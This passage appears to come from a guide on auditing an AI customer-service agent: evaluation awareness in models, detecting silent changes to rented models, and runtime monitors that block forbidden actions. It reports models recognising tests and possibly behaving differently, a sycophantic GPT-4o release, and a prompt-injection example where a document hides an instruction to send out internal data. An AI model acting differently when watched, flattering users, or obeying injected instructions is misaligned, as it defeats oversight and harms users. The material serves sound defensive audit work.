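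These figures measure what models can do when asked. They don't measure how often a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. The mix of transcripts may also have made the task easier, since many of the tests were short questions and many of the real transcripts were coding sessions.

Developers look for unprompted signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), the card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model mentioned a possible test in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

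A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic searched the model's internal values and found signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. In the summary's breakdown by turn, awareness appeared only in the internal values in 6.5% of turns, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Someone who read only the text would therefore have noticed about one in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness.

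The 9%, 41.1% and 29% figures come from different tests and methods, so they can't be used to rank the models. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that claims about evaluation awareness need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures.

Whether a model recognises a test matters for an audit only if recognition affects its behaviour, and some evidence suggests that it does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signal for "this is a test" changed safety-relevant behaviour. Training can make the problem harder to see. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, when OpenAI trained models not to act covertly against their instructions, covert actions became rarer but the models became more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

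Auditors can make tests more like real use. This takes care, because Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. Regenerating up to the last nine messages with another model didn't remove the effect. They recommend real transcripts from models in the same family as the one being tested. The shop can sample its own agent's conversations, but only after launch.

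An auditor with access to a model's internals can suppress these representations and check whether the violation rate changes. Anthropic suppressed them in Claude Mythos Preview. A company that only has API access to its model can't do this.

If the tests remain recognisable as tests, the auditor can narrow the claim or withhold it. Anthropic did not report full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model's responses had often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that it does not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit procedure that produces a restricted claim instead of a score.

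Developers also watch models after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show about behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers use Astra with tools. The refund agent uses tools in most of its work, so the shop could compare the agent's violation rate in real conversations with the rate in the auditor's tests. A clearly higher rate with customers would be reason to distrust the tests, although the customers' messages may just be harder.

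## Finding out whether the audited system is still the one in use

After the audit, the shop wants to keep relying on the violation rate the auditor measured. Four kinds of change can make that rate out of date, and hashes reveal only some of them.

| What changed | Example for the refund agent | Does a hash reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further | Yes, if the auditor can read the weight files |
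| Serving stack | The provider changes a default setting or a filter | Only in the parts that somebody hashes |
| Users or inputs | A recall brings in angry messages about kettles | No |
| Specification | The shop's lawyer narrows what R4 allows | A hash of the rules does, a hash of the agent doesn't |

The first three can cause drift, where the agent behaves differently than it did in the audit. Changing the specification does not change the agent's behaviour, but answers that complied with the old version may violate the new one.

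The shop can hash its own system prompt and tool settings. But it rents its model, so it can't read the weights or most of the serving stack and has to identify the model by its name.

### What a model's name refers to

A security finding about ordinary software gives an exact version or hash, so a later reader can check whether the finding applies to the program in use. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) write r(i; c) = s, where i is a name, c is the context of a request (its time, user and region) and s is the configuration that handles the request. They call the name referentially stable over a set of contexts if it leads to the same s in all of them, as an exact version or hash does.

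A claim that relies on an unstable name is "unbound". It may have been true of the system the auditor tested, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the system customers use now.

OpenAI has offered a partial remedy, a system_fingerprint field that comes with each answer and is meant to identify the configuration behind it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names, using one account and the same prompt, temperature and random seed.

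| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Model names with dates are supposed to refer to fixed versions. Yet even for the most stable one, two randomly chosen answers would have the same fingerprint less than one time in five. A check that required the fingerprint from the day of the audit would almost always fail.

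But a new fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean new behaviour. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what determines the fingerprint, and it might change whenever a request reaches a different group of machines. Ristea and Mavroudis call a name unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations, and fingerprints alone can't show that a difference is material. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

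### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday 27 April it was clear to staff that the model was misbehaving. They changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, people using "GPT-4o" had therefore encountered at least three combinations of weights and system prompt. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

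Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Even a perfect change detector would not have helped OpenAI, which knew that the weights had changed but had no release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it. The test scores looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

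A product can also get worse while the weights stay the same. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained about poorer answers. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traces the complaints to three changes around the model:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
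- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of messages.

Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm from the new instruction, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The changes didn't affect the API, the interface through which other companies' programs use the models, so somebody who monitored only the API would have noticed nothing. The shop should therefore run its checks on the complete agent as well as on the rented model.

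### Why identical requests give different numbers

Even at temperature zero, an unchanged model often gives different answers to the same request because of rounding differences in its calculations. Sending a rented model the same request every day and comparing the answers is therefore an unreliable way to check whether it has changed.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds it to 101. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. The computer running it keeps more digits, but the order of the additions can still affect the last digit.

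Rounding is only part of the explanation, since the same additions in the same order always give the same result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits the rest of the explanation to He and collaborators at the company Thinking Machines Lab. A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software may change the order of additions depending on the batch's size. The probabilities for one customer's request can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that if the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can swap them. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

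Besides batching, answers can change because servers save work by reusing earlier calculations for the beginning of a prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how this happens even when a server processes a request alone. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the noise was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token is less certain.

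An auditor who runs the model on their own machines can remove much of this noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the serving program SGLang in which the batch size doesn't affect the result. If the system fails to reproduce a stored answer exactly in this mode, something in the weights or the serving stack has changed. *LLM-42* (2026) lists safety audits among the jobs that need this exactness and notes that many others don't, so commercial providers have little reason to offer it for every request. The shop can't turn on such a mode at its provider, so it needs a statistical method.

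### Tracking the log-probabilities of one token

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, accept that the numbers fluctuate and look for shifts in their averages. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a token. Some providers return it for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The method has five steps:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.
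2. Collect N such responses at the time of the audit and N more now. N was 10 in the main experiments.
3. Average each token's log-probability over the old responses and over the new ones. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
4. Calculate the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages over all n tokens, S = (1/n) · Σ |old averageᵢ − new averageᵢ|.
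5. Run a permutation test on S by shuffling all 2N responses, as Rauba and colleagues do for changes in a prompt. A significant result means that the system has probably changed.

A single letter is enough because further training usually changes all the weights of a model, which affects its response to almost any prompt.

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models by training them a little more, deleting some weights or adding noise. They compared the method with MET, which looks for differences between the texts of longer answers, and with a set of algebra questions. The AUROC below measures how well each method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones.

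| Method | Prompts | AUROC | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1 letter | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MET | 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Algebra questions | 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |

An endpoint is one provider's address for one model. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices. The paper's token counts imply one new sample an hour, so ten new samples take ten hours to collect. Collecting ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

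The team then tracked 189 real endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users might expect these models to be more stable. None of the providers confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply to questions, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

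The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no change. One of them was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for which Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 fingerprints a few months later. The studies cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but the lack of change in the first makes it plausible that many new fingerprints reflect routine differences between machines that hardly affect the output.

Tracking can miss changes. A provider could recognise the prompt "x" and always return the old numbers for it, and a change that only makes answers shorter may leave the first token unchanged. An alarm also doesn't identify what changed. On one endpoint, the displayed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converts tokens to text.

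### How many alarms are false

Suppose the shop runs the permutation test every hour and raises an alarm whenever the result is significant at the 1% level. An endpoint that never changes will then produce

8,760 × 0.01 ≈ 88

false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so about 99 out of 100 alarms would be false. The shop's staff would soon stop reading them.

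For the real endpoints, the team therefore compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the previous 24 instead of using the permutation test. It flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule makes false alarms rare, but it must also miss an unknown number of small changes.

The shop could instead confirm each alarm with a new set of samples. If the two tests are independent, both give a false alarm only once in 10,000 times, or about 0.9 times a year. However, the size of the batches varies with the provider's traffic over the day, so samples from a quiet night may differ from those of a busy afternoon even if nobody has changed the system. The shop should therefore spread both the old and the new samples over all hours of the day.

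### When the provider returns only text

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service offering models from many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes from the output text alone. The method searches for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more first output tokens are tied as the most likely. At temperature zero, an unchanged model alternates between these tokens. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, so the same token appears every time.

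An unchanged model can also produce this result by chance. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all show the same token a quarter of the time. The method therefore averages over five prompts. In laboratory tests it performed almost as well as log-probability tracking, at a cost of about $2.20 per endpoint per year.

The method found eight lasting changes across 53 real endpoints in 23 days. One matches an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters on 29 January 2026. A redirect like this could have replaced the refund agent's audited model without any change to the shop's settings.

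Some faults affect only part of the traffic. InfoQ (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Ten samples taken at the peak would have contained only one or two faulty answers on average, which is easy to mistake for noise.

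### Testing for a cheaper substitute

Trackers compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't detect a provider that was already serving the wrong model on the day of the audit. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an endpoint serves the model its provider advertises, even if the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper substitute. The test has to tolerate differences between honest providers of the same model, which choose their own temperature, may penalise repeated words and sometimes add a default system prompt.

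The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model. After collecting one answer to each of 200 prompts, the auditor feeds the answers to that copy and calculates how surprising each token is, measured as s = −log p. The score of a whole answer is

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²),

where Hₜ is the surprise that the model would expect on average at position t, and σₜ² is the variance. Answers from the advertised model usually have a z near 0, and values above 3 are rare.

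An honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all answers together. The auditor can correct for most of this shift by choosing the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero. Individual answers from a substitute still stand out, because they contain words that the advertised model would hardly ever choose. The endpoint fails if too many scores remain above 3. To set the limit, the auditor runs the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and takes the strictest limit that would pass all of them at least 95% of the time. In one experiment, the limit was 7 answers out of 200.

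Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints they had classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the experiments with short answers, MET and another earlier test detected none of the main substitutes at that 10% rate after the team adjusted both tests to tolerate the same honest differences. An audit with the new test cost less than $0.16 in requests.

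The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the older release answered a quarter of the requests. An older release might well treat legal questions differently, so a pass doesn't guarantee that R4's violation rate still holds. The shop may not be able to use the test, because it requires the model's weights, which the companies behind most closed models don't share.

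### Asking whether the change matters

The methods described so far detect that something has changed or that the wrong model is answering, but the shop mainly wants to know whether the agent now breaks R4 more often. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tests for a change in one chosen behaviour and treats the evidence as a bettor's winnings.

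In a simplified version for R4, the bettor starts with $1. The shop sends the agent a prompt from the audit, and a grader judges the old and the new answer. If only the new answer breaks the rule, the bettor's money grows by 40%. If only the old one does, it shrinks by 40%. Otherwise it stays the same. If the agent hasn't changed, both outcomes are equally likely, and the bettor can't expect to gain. After nine prompts on which only the new answer breaks the rule, and none on which only the old one does, the bettor has

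1.4⁹ ≈ $20.70.

The shop raises an alarm when the total reaches $20. If nothing has changed, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs and however often the shop checks the total. A shop that starts a new test every month should therefore expect at most 0.6 false alarms a year. In the full method, the grader can give any score between 0 and 1, and a small neural network learns from earlier prompts how to bet.

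The auditor also chooses a tolerance, which is the largest difference in behaviour that is acceptable. The method shrinks the winnings in each round accordingly, so the bettor is not expected to get rich from a difference within the tolerance. The shop could set the tolerance to the difference it sees between two harmless wordings of its system prompt.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models in stages and tested whether their output had become more toxic. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected almost 80% of the smallest changes within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. In another experiment, they trained the same model on ordinary language tasks. Its average toxicity rose, and the version trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences became more toxic than a version that somebody had deliberately trained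 to refuse less. After an update, the shop should therefore also test rules unrelated to the update.

The grader's mistakes affect the method's results, and the method isn't designed to detect very isolated changes such as backdoors. It also needs answers from the old system. The provider may withdraw the old model, so the shop should keep the prompts and answers from the audit.

### Hardware attestation

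All these tests infer what the provider is running from its output. With attestation, the provider's hardware supplies the evidence. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer isolated from the rest. When the model starts, the environment records hashes of the weights and the serving configuration. It signs each answer with a key tied to this record. The auditor can check the signature against the approved hashes without seeing the weights.

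According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the auditor has to trust the provider to set up the environment correctly and operate it honestly. After that, the provider can't alter a signed answer or swap the model unnoticed, even if it knows all the auditor's test prompts. But attestation gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. The auditor also has to trust the hardware maker, whose keys are ultimately used to authenticate the record.

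Attestation needs suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key management system that, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, does not yet exist for AI. It also needs the provider's cooperation, which a small shop can hardly demand. And if OpenAI's fingerprints do correspond to separate configurations, an attested model might produce a hundred or more different records in two months, and the auditor would have to decide which to approve.

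A provider could instead send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model produced an answer and reveals nothing else about the model. These proofs are still too slow for everyday use. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a system that needs several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Even if one proof took a minute and covered a whole conversation, the shop's 20,000 weekly conversations would take about two weeks of computing.

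### Changes in customers and rules

Neither attestation nor a tracker detects changes in how customers use the system. OpenAI writes that by the time of the GPT-4o episode, people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Excessive agreement does more harm in such conversations than in requests for help with a spreadsheet.

The shop can watch for this by counting topics. In a normal week, about 200 of its 20,000 conversations involve the law. Chance alone would rarely take that number above 240 if customers wrote independently, though one faulty product can prompt many similar messages. If the number rises to 600 and the unchanged agent still breaks R4 in 1% of these conversations, the shop will have six violations a week instead of two. The shop can work this out without repeating the tests, by applying the new proportions to the old results. It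 needs new tests only if customers start asking about something the audit didn't cover.

If the shop's lawyer changes R4, the shop can have the stored answers regraded under the new text. This works if the change narrows or widens the definition of legal advice. If the new rule also forbids tax advice, the stored prompts probably include too few tax questions, and somebody has to write more.

### When to audit again

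Without a reliable way to identify the model, auditors can only repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every conversation as one that might involve an unaudited system. Ristea and Mavroudis consider both burdensome. The shop can save work by fitting each repeat audit to what has changed.

| Event | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| New weights or a new model version | Repeat all behaviour tests |
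| A new system prompt, tool, filter or decoding setting | Repeat all behaviour tests |
| A tracker alarm that new samples confirm | Run the behavioural-shift test for each rule, and the full tests if it finds a change |
| A different mix of customer messages | Reweight the old results and test any new kinds of message |
| A new version of a rule | Grade the stored answers again and add prompts where needed |
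| Three months without any of these | Run the behavioural-shift test and grade a new random sample of real conversations |

Even a small edit to the system prompt can justify repeating the whole audit. The instruction that made Claude Code worse was only two sentences long. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and removes lines one at a time to measure their effects. It also plans a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable.

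The three-month limit is a matter of judgement, and an organisation with higher stakes would choose a shorter one. A limit is needed because a change can escape every trigger in the table. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning got past code reviews and automated tests. It appeared only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour, so a tracker that sends a single letter and reads a single token would never have encountered it.

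## Enforcing rules on actions while the model runs

Even when an estimated violation rate is still valid, some violations can occur. The shop can prevent forbidden actions from taking effect because the refund agent can't move money by itself. The program that carries out the agent's refund requests can first check each one against R2, "no refund above $500 without recorded human approval", and block any that break it. The shop can then rely on R2 without estimating how often the agent tries to break it.

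### The reference monitor

The idea comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel assumed that some of them might be malicious and could run any program they liked. Nobody could predict what such programs would do. The panel therefore proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user is authorised to do. It has three requirements:

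1. Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
2. The system always invokes it. Any program that is exempt becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements itself.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson describes a Honeywell operating system that failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system did something on the program's behalf, such as reading input. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor at those times either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

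Anderson also thought testing was poor proof of security. If testers fail to break in, the system may be secure or they may have missed a flaw. Similarly, an auditor who finds no violations in a sample of conversations may have missed rare ones.

The refund agent can take the place of the malicious user in this design. The shop only has to assume that the agent might request anything, not that it is hostile. A second language model that reviews the agent's requests may be useful, but it isn't a reference monitor, because nobody can analyse it completely.

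### R2 as a test of one request

Suppose the agent requests a refund r. Let T be the total that the order would have received in refunds if this one went through, A the record of approvals, and S the list of staff who may approve refunds. A small program, the gate, allows the request if

T ≤ $500, or there is an approval a in A with order(a) = order(r), limit(a) ≥ T and approver(a) in S.

If a customer has already received $300 for an order and the agent requests another $300, T is $600. The gate refuses the request unless there is an approval of at least $600 for that order. The wording of R2 left open whether to count the whole order or only the new request, and the gate counts the whole order.

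This test doesn't depend on the model M, the prompt x or the distribution D. Even if the agent accepts a customer's claim that a manager approved the refund by phone, the gate checks only the approval record. The provider can also replace the model without affecting the result. A program can now check R2 exactly, as it could PermitRootLogin, because the rule applies to a proposed action rather than to the model's behaviour.

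This guarantee depends on a few conditions:

- Every refund passes through the gate. The simplest way to arrange this is to give the payment credentials to the gate and not to the agent.
- The approval record is sound. Staff can write to it after logging in, and the agent can't.
- The other facts are right. The gate needs an up-to-date total for the order, in the right currency.
- The approved version of the gate is the one in use.

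An auditor can check most of this like any other configuration, by hashing the gate's code and reviewing who has access to the credentials and the approval record. Sending test requests for $500.00 and $500.01, each with and without approval, shows whether the gate applies the limit correctly.

Some software makes the first condition easier to meet. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a program that runs scripts written in a language with no built-in access to the computer. A script can access the computer only through operations the program provides, and the program checks each operation against a policy.

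The guarantee covers only the refunds that customers receive. The agent may still request a forbidden refund or tell a customer that $900 is on its way after the gate has blocked the payment.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a system's steps and halt the system before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has no information about what the system will do next or might have done instead. A rule must therefore meet three conditions:

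- It must be possible to judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation must show after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. In symbols, let P be the set of acceptable runs and σ[..i] the first i steps of a run σ. P is a safety property if, for every σ that is not in P,

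there is an i such that σ[..i] followed by any continuation τ is not in P.

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them, because it must be able to prevent a violation by halting the system. The table applies this to some rules the shop might want.

| Rule | Safety property? | Can the monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| R2: no refund above $500 without approval | Yes | Yes |
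| R3: identity check before any account change | Yes | Yes, if it keeps a record of earlier actions |
| Every eligible customer eventually gets a refund | No, the refund could always still come | No |
| Every eligible customer gets a refund within five days | Yes | No, halting the agent doesn't stop the clock |
| The agent would have decided the same way if the customer had written in German | No, it depends on a run that never happened | No |
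| R4: no legal advice | Yes | Only if a program can recognise legal advice |

R4 has the right form, since the agent can't unsend legal advice. But Schneider's monitors need a computable yes-or-no test for each step, and R4 doesn't have one.

A monitor that can also insert actions, such as issuing an overdue refund itself, can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. A monitor that can only halt the agent can sometimes enforce a stricter rule in place of the one it can't enforce, since forbidding more runs never breaks a safety property. But the stricter rule also stops acceptable runs. In the extreme case, an agent forbidden to take any action satisfies R2, R3 and R4.

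### Policy languages

The shop could build R2 into the gate's code, but an auditor can check the rule more easily if it stands in a separate file. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, developed a language called Cedar for rules about who may do what. R2 could look like this in Cedar, with amounts in cents:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when { context.totalCents > 50000 }
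unless { context.approved };
```

A separate rule would permit refunds in general, and a "forbid" rule in Cedar always overrides a "permit" rule. In AWS's service for running agents, Cedar policies apply to all tool requests that pass through a gateway. AWS argues that this works on a large scale only if people can reason about the policies more easily than about the agent's behaviour. This condition is close to Anderson's third requirement.

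Cedar evaluates each request separately and always gives the same answer to the same request (InfoQ, 2026). This makes policies easy to audit, but it also means Cedar can't add up earlier refunds or look for an earlier approval. Another program has to supply "totalCents" and "approved" with each request, so the auditor has to check that program too. A newer AWS language, Dogwood, extends Cedar with temporal conditions on earlier tool calls.

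Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, could express R2 in the same way if the shop added the proposed action and its amount to the policy's input.

### Whether blocking actions helps the agent succeed

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case where a gate made an agent both safer and more useful. They used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers with the help of a database. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. An agent succeeds if the database is in the right state at the end.

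With the small model GPT-4o mini, 78% of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message, so someone reading the transcript could think the agent had done its job. The researchers added four gates, each of which checks the proposed request against the current database. The gates block cancellations that the policy doesn't allow, wrong baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to a record that the agent hasn't read.

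| Test | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 250 runs | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated with 750 new runs | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, tasks solved in all five attempts | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 runs | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gates helped because a forbidden cancellation ruins the final state of the database, but if a gate blocks it, the agent can still do something else. Most of the improvement came from the 26 of 50 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with gates solved it in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain, because Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

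The researchers checked the gates by comparing each refusal with a reference solution to the task. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were right, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. An exact rule can be wrong, and a wrong rule produces the same error every time it applies. The shop should therefore review a sample of its gate's refusals, as it does with its grader's verdicts.

Some of the improvement may have come from the messages explaining each refusal rather than from the blocking. The team also used the same 50 tasks to write and test the gates, and didn't test whether stressing the four rules in the prompt would have worked just as well.

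If one of these gates crashes, the request goes through. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, but it would break the guarantee for R2. The shop's gate should refuse a refund when it can't determine whether it is allowed, just as a server scanner doesn't report a pass after an error.

Gates did not help with retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden requests. Success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, mainly because a faulty gate blocked valid second attempts. If the shop's payment system can enforce the $500 limit and check for approval itself, a separate gate adds little.

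### Rules about where an action came from

The monitor can check R2 using only the request and some records, but other rules depend on what influenced the agent. Suppose an assistant has to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary, and the document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outsider. Sending an email is normally fine, so the monitor needs to know more than the type of action to decide whether to allow it.

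*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor called FORGE for such cases. It records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and tracks each event's provenance by linking it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. For example, a message written by the model depends on everything in the model's context.

Before an action takes place, FORGE evaluates rules written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. A rule against the email could look like this in simplified form:

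```
Outside(e) :- FromOutside(e).
Outside(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Outside(d).
Deny(a)    :- EmailToOutsider(a), Outside(a), Secret(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The first two lines mark an event as "Outside" if it came from an outside source or depends on an event that is already marked, so the mark passes along a chain of any length. Similar rules, not shown here, mark events that depend on secret data. The last line denies an email to an outsider if the email carries both marks. Datalog always reaches a single answer from a finite set of facts, so FORGE always reaches a decision on a request.

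R2 takes one line in the same notation:

```
Deny(a) :- RefundAbove500(a), not Approved(a).
```

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never takes place, whatever the model outputs, as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are right. The same two conditions apply to the shop's gate.

Palumbo and colleagues also used τ²-bench, with three stronger models. FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The small retail gain fits what Reddy and colleagues found. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on the airline tasks fell slightly, however, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

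In another test, a group of agents had to get a supervisor's approval before requesting data from a US database of drug labels. Without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. With FORGE, no unauthorised request succeeded. The agents reached the right answer in all 15 trials both with and without it. Runs with FORGE took 67 seconds on average instead of 59, because the agents had to ask for approval and try again. The checks themselves are fast, with a median decision time of less than a millisecond in the customer-service tests.

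### Labels that follow the data

FORGE works best when an agent uses tools with known effects, such as "issue refund". A programming agent can run any command, and the text of a command may not show which files it will read or where it will send them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detects these effects by running the command in a disposable copy of the file system.

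While the command runs, Tether records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or a network connection. It holds back outgoing network requests and translates the system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, which it then checks against a policy. If the policy allows the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both the changes and the requests.

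The policy uses information-flow labels, which record how sensitive the data in a file are. In one example, the levels are

Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret.

When a command copies a file, the copy gets the original's label or the destination folder's label, whichever is higher. If a file's contents reach the agent, the agent's context also takes on that file's label.

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with three commands. A company keeps its server inventory in a Sensitive file. The agent may read it, but the policy lets the agent upload only Public files to an outside website. A status report starts out as Public.

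| Command | Report's label beforehand | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

Commands 1 and 3 are identical, so a monitor that checked only the command would have to treat them the same way. It would either let the inventory out or block a harmless report.

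Labels overestimate how far information spreads. If a program reads one file and then writes another, the system calls don't show whether the second file contains anything from the first, so Tether treats it as if it does. Tether enforces this stricter rule because no monitor can enforce the exact one. As Schneider showed, whether information flowed from one place to another depends partly on what would have happened in other runs.

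The researchers also proved seven properties of their policy with Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. One is that if the agent starts without Secret data, no permitted sequence of actions, of any length, can bring Secret data into its context. This proof is feasible, unlike one about a large language model's behaviour, because it covers only 24 rules and 11 kinds of action. It assumes that Tether translates the system calls correctly, which the team tested on generated examples.

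To evaluate Tether, the team replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for agents that write software and manage computers.

| Benchmark | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
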